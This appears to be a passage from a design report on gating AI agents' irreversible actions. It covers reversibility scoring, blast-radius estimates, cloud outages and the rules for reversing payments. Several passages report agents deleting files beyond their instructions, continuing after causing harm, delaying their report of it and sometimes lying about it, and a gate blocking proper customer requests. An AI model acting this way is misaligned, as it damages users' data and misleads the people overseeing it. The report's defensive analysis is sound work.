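| Compensation | Another action offsets it at a named loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the fare difference |
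| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| External side effect | The action reaches someone outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

The airline tools have no exact inverses because even rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number.

When an agent proposes a change, POLAR works as follows:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made.
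2. It looks up ways to undo the proposed calls, starting with the latest, and checks any conditions against that state.
3. It assembles these into a candidate reverse sequence and scores each step.
4. It gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
5. It refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

POLAR does not use a language model to decide, and it does not try out the reverse sequence. Kang and colleagues also built versions that ask the user for consent or only keep a log, but they report comparative results only for the version that refuses.

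A step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 20% scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76, so POLAR refuses the call. At that weight, the largest acceptable loss is just under 16%. The score combines doubt about the entry with the size of the loss, although the two need different responses. A certain loss of 24% also scores 0.76, as does an undo with no loss and a weight of 0.76. Better documentation might settle the doubt about the undo, but it would not reduce the certain loss.

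The score also depends on the situation when the call is made, so a cancellation right that expires in an hour can get full weight even if nobody is likely to notice a mistake until the next day. The scale was also coarse in practice. A set of 979 reverse sequences that passed the gate had only four different scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81).

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step makes sense when one step is irreversible, since an average could still be high if the other nine steps were harmless. The rule works badly when small losses add up. If an agent makes ten $100 bookings that each cost $10 to cancel, and the weights are 1, each step scores 0.90 and the sequence passes, although undoing it would cost $100. A single $100 booking with a $25 cancellation fee scores 0.75 and fails.

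POLAR calculates a cumulative loss but uses it only to choose among sequences that have already passed. Its formula multiplies each step's shortfall from 1 by the loss again, so the ten bookings total only 0.10. Canonaco and colleagues add up the costs along the way back, which suits this case better. A designer could keep the weakest-step rule and add a spending limit for the whole task, similar to the pre-approved budget that Waghmare and Sufi allow for compensable actions.

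### What POLAR did in its trial

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and safety method. The table shows the average task reward in the airline domain without a gate, and how POLAR changed the reward in each of the three domains. Higher rewards are better.

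| Model | Airline reward, no gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

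Reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. The weaker agents gained in the airline domain, while the two strongest lost there and lost much more in retail. In retail, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which it treats as external side effects. These can be what the customer asked for, so blocking them is a plausible reason for the losses. All six models are well behind today's leading ones, and these results give little reason to expect stronger agents to gain.

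The airline reward gain for Qwen3 8B looks real, at 0.119 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.184) when Kang and colleagues matched runs by task. It is much less clear that POLAR's search for a way to undo changes produced the gain. In a separate test, they let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. The intervals overlap, so the two versions may be equally good, but a gate that blocks almost every change is far simpler to build.

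Task reward also does not measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so we cannot tell from the trial how many mistakes POLAR stopped or how many proper requests it refused.

### The value of being able to decide later

An irreversible action has a further drawback even when it looks right on present information, because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about developing wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year.

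The office assistant faces a small version of the problem. It can permanently delete an old client folder today, which saves $10 in storage this month and $40 afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the tax office will want the papers, in which case they are worth $300, and the firm will know by the end of the month. The firm has three choices:

- Delete now: 10 + 40 = $50.
- Commit now to keeping the folder: 0.1 × 300 = $30.
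- Wait a month and then decide: 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40 = $66.

If the firm compares only the two immediate commitments, it deletes the folder. Waiting is better than either because the firm can find out whether it needs the papers before deciding to keep or delete them.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of keeping the choice open as

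E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

where E is the expected value and both payoffs are those from next month on. Here it is 66 − max(30, 40) = $26. This option value can never be negative, because the firm can always ignore the news and do what it would have done anyway. The argument doesn't require the firm to dislike risk.

Waiting also costs the firm this month's $10 saving, so the net gain from waiting is $16. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The firm should therefore delete the folder today only if this month's storage costs more than $26.

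Investment theorists use "option value" to mean the gain over the best immediate choice, which is $16 here. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) treats them as separate concepts. In this example they differ by the cost of waiting, which supports Traeger's view.

Being able to undo a deletion cheaply can change the decision. If a supplier keeps a copy for the month and will restore it for $20, deleting now is worth 10 + 0.1 × (300 − 20) + 0.9 × 40 = $74, which is more than waiting is worth. Deleting remains the better choice as long as restoring costs less than $100 and the copy stays available until the firm hears from the tax office.

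OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that the argument for waiting fails if there is nothing to learn. Likewise, holding an agent's irreversible action for approval has option value only if the reviewer can learn something during the pause, so a reviewer who approves by reflex adds delay without information.

The argument is also less general when the choice is how much to commit rather than whether to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

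Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay may avoid spending on unnecessary controls but lets lasting damage build up. In the folder example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone steals the papers during the extra month, and that the theft would cost the firm $1,000. That adds an expected $50 to the cost of waiting, which then far exceeds the $26 option value, so the firm should delete the folder today. A gate that held every irreversible call would also delay urgent ones, such as filing an appeal due by midnight.

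## Estimating blast radius and stakes before an action runs

The sums about the old client folder started from a known loss of $300. Usually nobody supplies such a figure, so a designer has to work it out from how much the action can affect. The estimate answers five questions:

1. What can the agent's credential (the key or password that gives it access) reach?
2. What do this call's arguments select?
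3. What else depends on the selected items?
4. Who outside the organisation will receive the result or act on it?
5. How much does the action do per second, and how long would it take someone to stop it?

A designer can answer the first question once for each deployment and update the answer when permissions change. Software has to compute the answers to the others for each call. Multiplying the blast radius (the number of units affected) by the loss per unit then gives the stakes.

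### What the credential can reach

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorisation in agents, describes finding the upper bound by drawing a graph of permissions and listing every resource the agent can reach. If the accountancy firm's assistant can write to an archive of 9,000 client folders, one mistaken deletion could remove them all. This bound covers only what the agent can change directly, not the effects on other systems that may rely on those folders.

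The graph should show the permissions the agent really has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the deployed credential allows writing. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record of each agent's credentials, reachable data and tools, which reviewers can inspect before deployment and compare between releases. It argues that many dangerous changes show up as changes in configuration before they cause an incident.

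Designers can also lower the bound on the damage an action can do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits, starting with a sandbox around the program and ending with caps on requests and spending. It says the sandbox in Codex CLI, a coding agent, makes a fully automatic mode acceptable because it bounds the damage. Tighter limits also stop the agent from doing some useful work.

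The upper bound is too crude to be a gate's only input, because it is 9,000 folders whether the assistant deletes one folder or all of them.

### What the call selects

Suppose an agent has to delete one client's duplicate invoices from a database table of 80,000 rows. The command deletes 12 rows if the agent includes the right filter, but all 80,000 if it leaves the filter out.

Software can count the rows a deletion would remove by first running a read-only query with the same filter. Other users may add rows between the count and the deletion, so it is safer to delete inside a database transaction, check how many rows were removed, and make the change permanent only if the number is as expected. A gate could allow a deletion of 12 rows and hold any deletion of more than 50. If the filter names the wrong client and also happens to match 12 rows, the count will not reveal the mistake, so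 someone has to check which rows matched.

File paths need the same treatment. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis of a command that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran when it deleted most of a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then "~/", the user's entire home directory. It differed from a routine clean-up by at most three characters, but expanding the paths and counting the files beforehand would have shown how many more files it would delete.

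Sometimes an action's arguments contain only a reference to the thing it will change. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm that hijacked agents do, covers ten office tools that can make changes. When an agent sends an email, software can tell from the arguments whether an outsider will receive it, but to learn who a meeting cancellation affects, it has to look up who was invited.

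**Footprints**, the lists of resources that Kovalenko and Redchych attach to each EffectWorld tool, let software do part of the work of estimating blast radius. Each entry is a pattern that the call's arguments fill in. The tool for updating a calendar event has the footprint `event:{event_id}`, so a call for event 17 can write only to `event:17`. The search tool reads `event:*`, where the asterisk means every event. Software also uses an asterisk when it analyses a call before it knows an argument. In a calendar with 240 events, an update with an unknown identifier could therefore affect at most 240 events, and that limit falls to one once the identifier is known.

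Footprints also show when calls interact. For example, an update to event 17 overlaps with a search of all events, so EffectWorld runs them in order. After a run, its verifier fails any task in which something outside the goal changed. Before extra training, the small model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 test tasks. The verifier catches these changes only after they happen, which is harmless in a simulation. A gate could use the same declarations to compare a call's footprint with the items the user mentioned before it runs.

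A footprint can be no more accurate than its declaration. It covers only what the tool itself reads and writes, so cancelling event 17 has the same footprint whether two people or two hundred planned to attend.

### Dependents and outside recipients

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' risk awareness, gives one score for how many things an action touches and another for how much depends on them. A personal draft and a company-wide email template are each one document, but many teams rely on the template. Separate scores keep a designer from estimating an action's impact only by the number of files it touches.

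For online services, *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) puts numbers on dependence. Its system, GuardedAct, estimates the blast radius of a proposed repair as

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

where the sum runs over every service *s* within three links of the one the agent acts on. The weight *w* is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of a simulated period in which action *a* degrades the service. GuardedAct counts a service as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

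Say an agent is about to restart a login service. In the simulation, checkout (weight 0.6) is degraded half the time, search (0.9) a tenth of the time, and monthly reporting (0.05) all the time. The blast radius is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.44.

GuardedAct stops at three links because a pilot study found less than 2% of the total degradation beyond them. That study covered computer services, so its result may not carry over to chains that run through people. GuardedAct also splits its scores into low, medium and high at the 33rd and 66th percentiles of 50 past incidents, so "low" means smaller than most of those incidents, which could still be bad. Traffic is a poor proxy for stakes, because a critical service such as a hospital's emergency line may get few requests.

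Outside recipients are easy to undercount. An email to a single mailing-list address may reach 300 clients, so software has to expand the list before counting recipients. Involving an outsider can also make an action more severe. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, creating a calendar event can reach level 2 on the severity scale if the event stays internal and level 4 if it involves an outsider.

### Speed, and the loss of 48,000 files

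An action that takes time can do only part of its damage before someone stops it. If it can affect *N* items at a rate of *r* per second and someone stops it after *t* seconds, the number affected is

min(N, r × t)

A much-reported case from September 2026 provides figures for such an estimate, although they come from the developer's own account. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer wrote in a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

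InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer was repairing software for analysing stock-option data and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While clearing the old environment, the agent followed the junctions into the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

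The unwanted deletions averaged about 468 files a second. Somebody who stopped the agent after 30 seconds would have lost about 14,000 files at that rate, and stopping it after two minutes would have saved none. Human supervision is therefore a weak safeguard against a fast action unless the person reviews it before it starts.

The second step of the procedure would have caught this mistake. The arguments pointed to the test environment, but resolving the junctions would have produced a list of over 55,000 files, most of them in the live project. The first step would also have helped, since read-only access to the live files would have limited the deletion to the test environment. A cap of 8,000 deletions, a cruder protection, would have stopped the agent after about 15 seconds, but all 8,000 could have been live files if the agent had reached those first.

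Designers can't rely on the agent to report harm in time. In this case, it didn't tell the developer that it had broken something until it had finished. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits in which agents mishandled files. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% lied about it. These shares probably overstate how badly agents behave, because agents that notice a mistake in time may seldom appear in such reports. Even so, designers have little reason to assume that the agent will stop itself and use a small *t* in the formula.

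### Delegation as an amplifier

A call that creates a sub-agent may have only two arguments, a name and a task description, and neither shows what the sub-agent will do. The sub-agent's blast radius depends on the credentials it receives, how long they last, and whether it can create its own agents.

A limit that looks cautious for one agent does little when that agent can create others, unless the limit covers the whole group. If an agent can create three sub-agents, and each new agent can do the same for two more generations, the first call can lead to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 new agents. If each may send 20 emails a minute, together they can send 780 a minute.

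Similarly, the arguments for granting a credential may list one agent and one permission, but the permission can cover all 9,000 client folders for as long as it lasts. To estimate the radius, software has to repeat the first step, with the permission graph now including the recipient and anyone the recipient can pass the access to.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording who may delegate what, and lists controls such as expiring credentials, speed limits on transactions, and caps on how far a failure can spread between agents. It also points out a weakness in assessing agents one at a time. If a company builds hundreds of agents from a template with overly broad credentials, every agent has the same fault, but no individual assessment shows the combined exposure.

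### From reach to expected and worst-case loss

The simplest estimate of stakes is the number of units affected times the loss per unit. If replacing a deleted invoice by hand costs $15, deleting the wrong 12 costs $180 and deleting all 80,000 costs $1.2 million.

To get the expected loss, the designer multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the agent names the wrong client in one call in 100 and omits the filter in one call in 10,000:

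| Mistake | Chance per call | Rows lost | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong client | 1 in 100 | 12 | $180 | $1.80 |
| Missing filter | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | $1.2 million | $120.00 |

The expected loss is $121.80 per call, and over 98% of it comes from the rarer mistake, the missing filter. A firm that tested the agent on 1,000 calls would have about a 90% chance of not seeing that mistake. It would probably conclude that the average loss was around $1.80, which is too low by a factor of nearly 70. When rare outcomes account for most of the expected loss, an average from a limited number of calls will usually be too low.

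Even a correct average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. An action that costs $121.80 every time is a nuisance, but one that occasionally costs $1.2 million could close a small firm. The designer should therefore record the worst plausible loss next to the expected loss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* applies a similar principle to test results by withholding a profile from any agent that fails a critical safety requirement, however good its average performance.

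In this example, a gate that holds every deletion of more than 50 rows removes the worst case and lowers the expected loss by $120, without holding routine calls. If the firm can instead restore the table from a tested backup for $2,000, the missing filter adds only $0.20 per call to the expected loss. The loss per unit depends on how reversible the action is, and it may also change with scale. The firm could probably reconstruct 12 invoices from its bank statements, but losing all 80,000 might also make it miss a tax deadline.

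A total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Taking $1 from each of 10,000 customers and taking $10,000 from one tenant both add up to $10,000, but only the second could make someone lose their home. *AURA-Eval* scores how vulnerable the affected people or systems are. For people, it considers age, technical literacy and differences in power. For systems, it contrasts a game server with a controller that protects lives.

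It also matters whether the party that bears the loss agreed to the risk, as the firm did and a former client did not. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour by agents, records whether the affected party is the user, a third party, the system's owner or the public, separately from a severity score of 0 to 5. A single number, like the 1 to 10 risk scores that Anthropic has given to agents' actions, cannot show who would be harmed. A gate could set one limit for the total loss and a much lower one for the loss to any single outsider.

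These estimates depend on the designer knowing which system the call will reach, and they are useless if the agent mistakes a production database for a test copy.

### Two outages that began with small changes

Cloud companies have published detailed accounts of large failures, so the procedure can be tested on cases that nobody designed to suit it. Neither of the failures below was attributed to an AI agent, but an agent with the same access could make the same change.

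In February 2017, an authorised Amazon Web Services (AWS) employee was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing in S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017), one input was wrong, and the command removed a larger set of servers. Those servers supported two other subsystems, one that tracked the location of every stored object in the region and one that allocated space for new objects. Both had to restart completely, and S3 did not return to normal for more than four hours. Other services that relied on S3 also failed.

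The first step would have raised a warning before anyone typed the command, because a tool for a billing job could remove servers that the whole region needed. The second would have caught the error itself if the tool had listed the selected servers by subsystem and waited for confirmation. AWS's fixes correspond to the third and fifth steps. The tool now blocks removals that would take any subsystem below its minimum capacity, and it removes servers more slowly. The minimum is a particularly good safeguard because it doesn't depend on what the employee meant to type.

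AWS underestimated how long the restart would take because it had not completely restarted the two subsystems in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. It also had not accounted for the fact that the console for updating its public status page depended on S3, so for two hours it could not use the console to tell customers which services were down.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's report on a June 2025 incident. The failure began in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within quota. In May, Google released new code for these checks region by region, and the release went smoothly because no policy yet triggered the faulty part. On June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, and the system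 copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region.

Counting records would not have caught this incident. To a gate that checked only the arguments, the action would have looked like a small policy change, though a check for blank fields might have rejected it. The third step would have shown that Service Control read the policy in every region and that requests to Google's services depended on Service Control. A simulation like GuardedAct's would have predicted the crash only if it had included both the new code and a policy with blank fields.

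Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten, but they needed about 40 minutes to finish switching off the faulty code. The data change had reached every region long before then. If the system had copied it to one region and waited an hour before copying it to the next, the same response would have confined the crash to the first region. Google promised to spread such data gradually in future, even when there is a business reason to send it everywhere at once.

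The unlisted dependencies slowed recovery. When Service Control restarted in one of the largest regions, its many tasks overloaded the database they shared, so recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first public report took about an hour. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata warned that some of its checkout orders and payments might not go through, an effect Google could hardly have predicted from a map of its own services.

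In both outages, the tools for telling customers about the failure depended on the service that had failed. A designer who lists only what the product needs will miss such dependencies. The list for the third step should also include whatever people need to notice a mistake, stop it and restart the system, because those tools determine *t* in the fifth step.

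## When payments can be called back

Payment systems, or "rails", publish rules on who may take money back, for what reasons and until when, so a designer can look up how recoverable a payment is. The rules differ greatly between rails, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* puts wire releases, payment execution and settlement in one class, "move funds", and labels it irreversible.

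### Authorisation, settlement and finality

A payment usually goes through three stages. At authorisation, the payer's bank or card issuer approves it. At clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out what they owe each other. At settlement, the money moves between the banks. Finality is the point after which nobody can revoke the payment under the system's rules.

"Authorised" also has a legal meaning, that the payer agreed to the payment. A card issuer can approve a payment that the cardholder never agreed to, so a payment can be authorised by the issuer but unauthorised in law.

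Finality lets the recipient's bank rely on the money, but the payer may still have a claim against the recipient or against their own bank. People use "reversal" for four different ways of getting money back:

- **Cancellation** stops a payment before it settles.
- **A right of return** sends the money back on stated grounds, whether or not the recipient agrees.
- **A dispute** leaves the decision to someone else, such as a card issuer.
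- **A voluntary refund** is a new payment that the recipient chooses to make.

A cancellation can leave the payer exactly where they started. A return is compensable if the payer knows what it will cost. Disputes and voluntary refunds are hard to reverse because another person decides the outcome. A tool named "reverse payment" could do any of these four things, so a designer has to find out which one it does.

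### Cards

Online shops often authorise a card payment when the customer orders and collect the money when the goods ship. Until then, cancelling the order may be enough to stop the payment. Afterwards, the cardholder can ask the shop for a refund or open a dispute with the card issuer, which may take the money back from the shop's bank through a chargeback.

Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* limits disputes over goods that never arrive to 120 days from the last expected delivery date, and at most 540 days from the date of processing. That notice dates from about 2021, but Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* still gives 120 days as the usual limit. Separately, US law gives credit card holders 60 days from the first statement that shows a billing error, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that handles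 disputes for merchants.

A dispute also needs a valid reason. If an agent orders the wrong printer and it arrives as described, the cardholder has no obvious grounds for a dispute. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, predicts that some customers who regret a purchase will claim there was a problem with the delivery. If they succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss.

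### US bank transfers

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) carries payroll, bill payments and other US bank transfers in batches. Its rules, written by an association called Nacha, distinguish between debits, which pull money out of an account, and credits, which push money into one.

If a company debits a consumer's account without authorisation, or outside the terms the consumer agreed to, the consumer's bank has to restore the money once the consumer signs a statement saying so. Under the time limits in Nacha's *Return Efficiencies* (2026), the bank can return the debit until the banking day after the 60th calendar day following settlement. The general limit for other returns is the second banking day.

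The sender of a credit, such as a payment to a supplier, can try to pull the money back with a "reversal", a new debit that must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* allows reversals only for listed errors, mainly duplicates, wrong recipients, wrong amounts and certain wrong dates. An agent that reversed a payment for any other reason, such as a change of mind, would break the rules.

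A proper reversal can fail too. Under Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank does not have to process it and may send it back if the account holds too little money. The sender's bank can also request a return for any reason. The recipient's bank may refuse, but Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* requires it to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days.

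**Wire transfers** are harder to reverse. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire service, handles single transfers of up to a cent under $10 billion, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes its settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, allows cancellation in limited cases. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, once a bank has accepted an order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or a system rule allows it. If the recipient's bank has accepted the order, it must also have been unauthorised or have resulted from a listed mistake, such as a duplicate or a payment to someone not entitled to it.

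When a bank agrees to cancel a payment order it has already accepted, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 62A.4A-211* (2023) makes the sender liable for the bank's resulting losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees, even if the cancellation fails. A wire is therefore not compensable, because the cost of recovering it is neither known nor bounded.

**Instant payments** through the Federal Reserve's FedNow or the bank-owned RTP network reach the recipient within seconds and are final. The sender's bank can request the money back, but the sender has no right to it. Consumers have some protection under Regulation E, which covers person-to-person payments and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, according to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The regulation caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at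 $50 if they report it within two business days, according to Chargeflow, and at higher amounts after that. The consumer's bank may have to bear the rest, even if it cannot recover the money from the recipient.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Pulled payments are easier to reverse than pushed ones for euro payments within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), too. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive and the SEPA scheme rules, a consumer can claim a refund of a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if it was unauthorised. The refund does not cancel the underlying debt, so the company can still ask for its money.

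Payers have no such right with SEPA credit transfers, whether ordinary or instant. The payer's bank can ask for a duplicate back within ten banking days, and for a fraudulent or misdirected payment within 13 months. The recipient's bank can refuse, and in practice the recipient usually has to agree.

The UK's Faster Payments also arrive within seconds. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule does not cover a payer who chooses the wrong account or has a dispute with a genuine seller. It would therefore not reimburse a customer whose agent picked the wrong payee without being deceived.

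### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token, usually on a public blockchain, meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. A payer cannot recall a confirmed stablecoin payment. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that payments through x402, Coinbase's protocol for stablecoin payments over the web, give the payer no right to a chargeback.

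Many issuers can freeze tokens or reverse a transfer, so token payments are not strictly irreversible. But according to FBT Gibbons, most issuers do this only when a court or government agency demands it. Ordinary payers have no standard way to request it, and freezing the tokens doesn't return them to the payer. A freeze might help after a large theft, but it is unlikely to help someone whose agent ordered the wrong thing.

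### The rails compared

The table leaves out voluntary refunds, which are possible on every rail.

| Rail | Recovery window | Who must cooperate | Who usually bears the loss | Does it cover the payer's own mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Often 120 days (Visa) | The card issuer, which judges the dispute | The merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the payer | Not by itself; covers fraud and goods not delivered as agreed |
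| ACH debit, consumer account | About 60 days | The payer's bank, which must act on a valid claim | The company that took the money | No; covers unauthorised debits and breaches of the agreed terms |
| ACH credit | Five banking days | The recipient's bank, and the account must hold enough money | The payer if the reversal fails | Yes, for listed errors |
| Fedwire | None as of right after acceptance | The banks, and often the recipient | The payer | Only listed mistakes, and only with cooperation |
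| FedNow and RTP | None as of right | The recipient's bank, and often the recipient | The payer, or their bank if a consumer's transfer was unauthorised | Only by request |
| SEPA direct debit, consumer | Eight weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised | The payer's bank, which must refund | The company, which may still claim the debt | Yes, within eight weeks |
| SEPA credit transfer, ordinary or instant | Ten banking days for a duplicate, 13 months for fraud or a wrong account | The recipient's bank, and usually the recipient | The payer if they refuse | Only by request |
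| UK Faster Payments | 13 months for a fraud claim | Both banks, which must reimburse a valid claim | The two banks, up to £85,000 | No |
| Stablecoin | None | The recipient, or the issuer under a legal demand | The payer | No |

Payers have the strongest rights to recall a payment when someone else pulled the money. If an agent pushes the money out instead, its user usually has weaker rights, even when the amount and the recipient are the same.

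### A $500 invoice paid twice

Suppose the accountancy firm's assistant pays a supplier's $500 invoice on Monday and then pays it again by mistake. The firm notices on Thursday.

If the firm paid **by card**, it first asks the supplier for a refund. If the supplier refuses, the firm can dispute the second charge, and the invoice is good evidence that it owed only one payment. The card issuer then decides whether to reverse the charge. With a 120-day limit, the firm could have found the error at the end of the month and still disputed the charge.

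**If the firm pays by ACH credit**, the second payment settles on Tuesday, and a reversal must reach the supplier's bank by the following Tuesday. The firm sends one on Thursday, which is allowed because the payment was a duplicate. But the supplier has only $200 in the account. A reversal must be for exactly the original amount, so it cannot collect just the $200, and the supplier's bank returns it. The Clearing House (2021) confirmed that the sender may try again within the five days, in answer to a question about almost the same case. If the return arrives on Monday, the firm has one more day to try. After that, it can only request the money through its bank or ask the supplier directly.

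**A stablecoin payment** is final before anyone at the firm has seen it. The supplier can send $500 back, and an honest one probably will. If it refuses, the firm has to try to recover the money outside the payment system.

If the firm checks its accounts only once a month, the ACH window will usually have closed before anyone finds the duplicate. The firm will then depend on the supplier's willingness to return the money, much as it would with a stablecoin payment.

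### What an agent's mandate records

Several protocols from 2025 and 2026 record what a user allowed an agent to buy. The most detailed is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed and gave to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, in April 2026. *ActWithin* (2026) describes AP2's two main records. A Checkout Mandate authorises a purchase and, in its final form, contains the order the merchant signed. A Payment Mandate ties the payment to a payee, an amount, a payment method and that order.

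If the user will not be present, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as a total budget or a maximum number of purchases, and specify the cryptographic key that the agent must use. The agent later presents the open mandates with final mandates it has signed, so the merchant and the payment companies can check the purchase against the limits.

Suppose the firm allows up to $500 for printer toner, and the agent spends $480 on toner for a printer the firm no longer owns. The purchase passes every check. *RAILS* (2026) points out that a mandate limits what the agent could do but cannot establish whether the agent did the right thing. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2's mandates do not define escrow, reimbursement or dispute resolution, so AP2 does not provide a remedy either.

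Mandates also have to be protected from reuse. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues showing that AP2 implementations are vulnerable to replayed mandates unless the software ties each mandate to the context that produced it.

Other protocols record less about the user's wishes. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, standardises the checkout messages between agent and merchant. Each payment token works for only one merchant and one basket total, and a payment processor handles any refund. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes how x402 builds payment into the request for a web resource. x402 transfers the money but relies on a protocol such as AP2 to prove that the user authorised the payment.

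Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify that an authorised agent is present. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the user's identity and authorisation to what the agent did, as evidence for later disputes. But TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* identifies no agent-specific reason for a dispute in either card network's public guides, and no field in dispute files for a mandate's contents. A mandate may help one side win an existing kind of dispute, but it does not yet give the user new grounds for one.

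### Allowed, but wrong

If an agent has permission to pay but pays for the wrong thing, the user will want to call the payment unauthorised, because the caps on a consumer's loss and some of the longest recovery windows depend on that classification.

Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The official commentary covers a close human parallel to an AI agent that exceeds its authority. A consumer who gives a card or code to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

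Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the position between users and their banks largely settled, but CBA, the trade association for US consumer banks, found it uncertain how the rules apply to agents. Lande (2026) warned in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance from the regulator on how the rules apply to agents.

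One reason for doubt is that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. That gap probably doesn't help the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer. If the company behind the agent initiated it, the consumer gave that company access. Either way, the transfer looks authorised, so designers should plan for Goodwin's view until a court or regulator decides otherwise. A transfer by someone who obtained the consumer's card or code through fraud does count as unauthorised.

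The rules for other payment systems are similar. For credit cards, US law also recognises implied and apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent's provider does, according to Chargeflow, although the cardholder keeps the usual rights over goods that do not arrive as agreed. A business wire order generally binds the customer, even if it was unauthorised, provided the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The accountancy firm cannot rely on Regulation E, which protects only consumers. In the UK, the Treasury has asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents, but it had published no response by mid-November.

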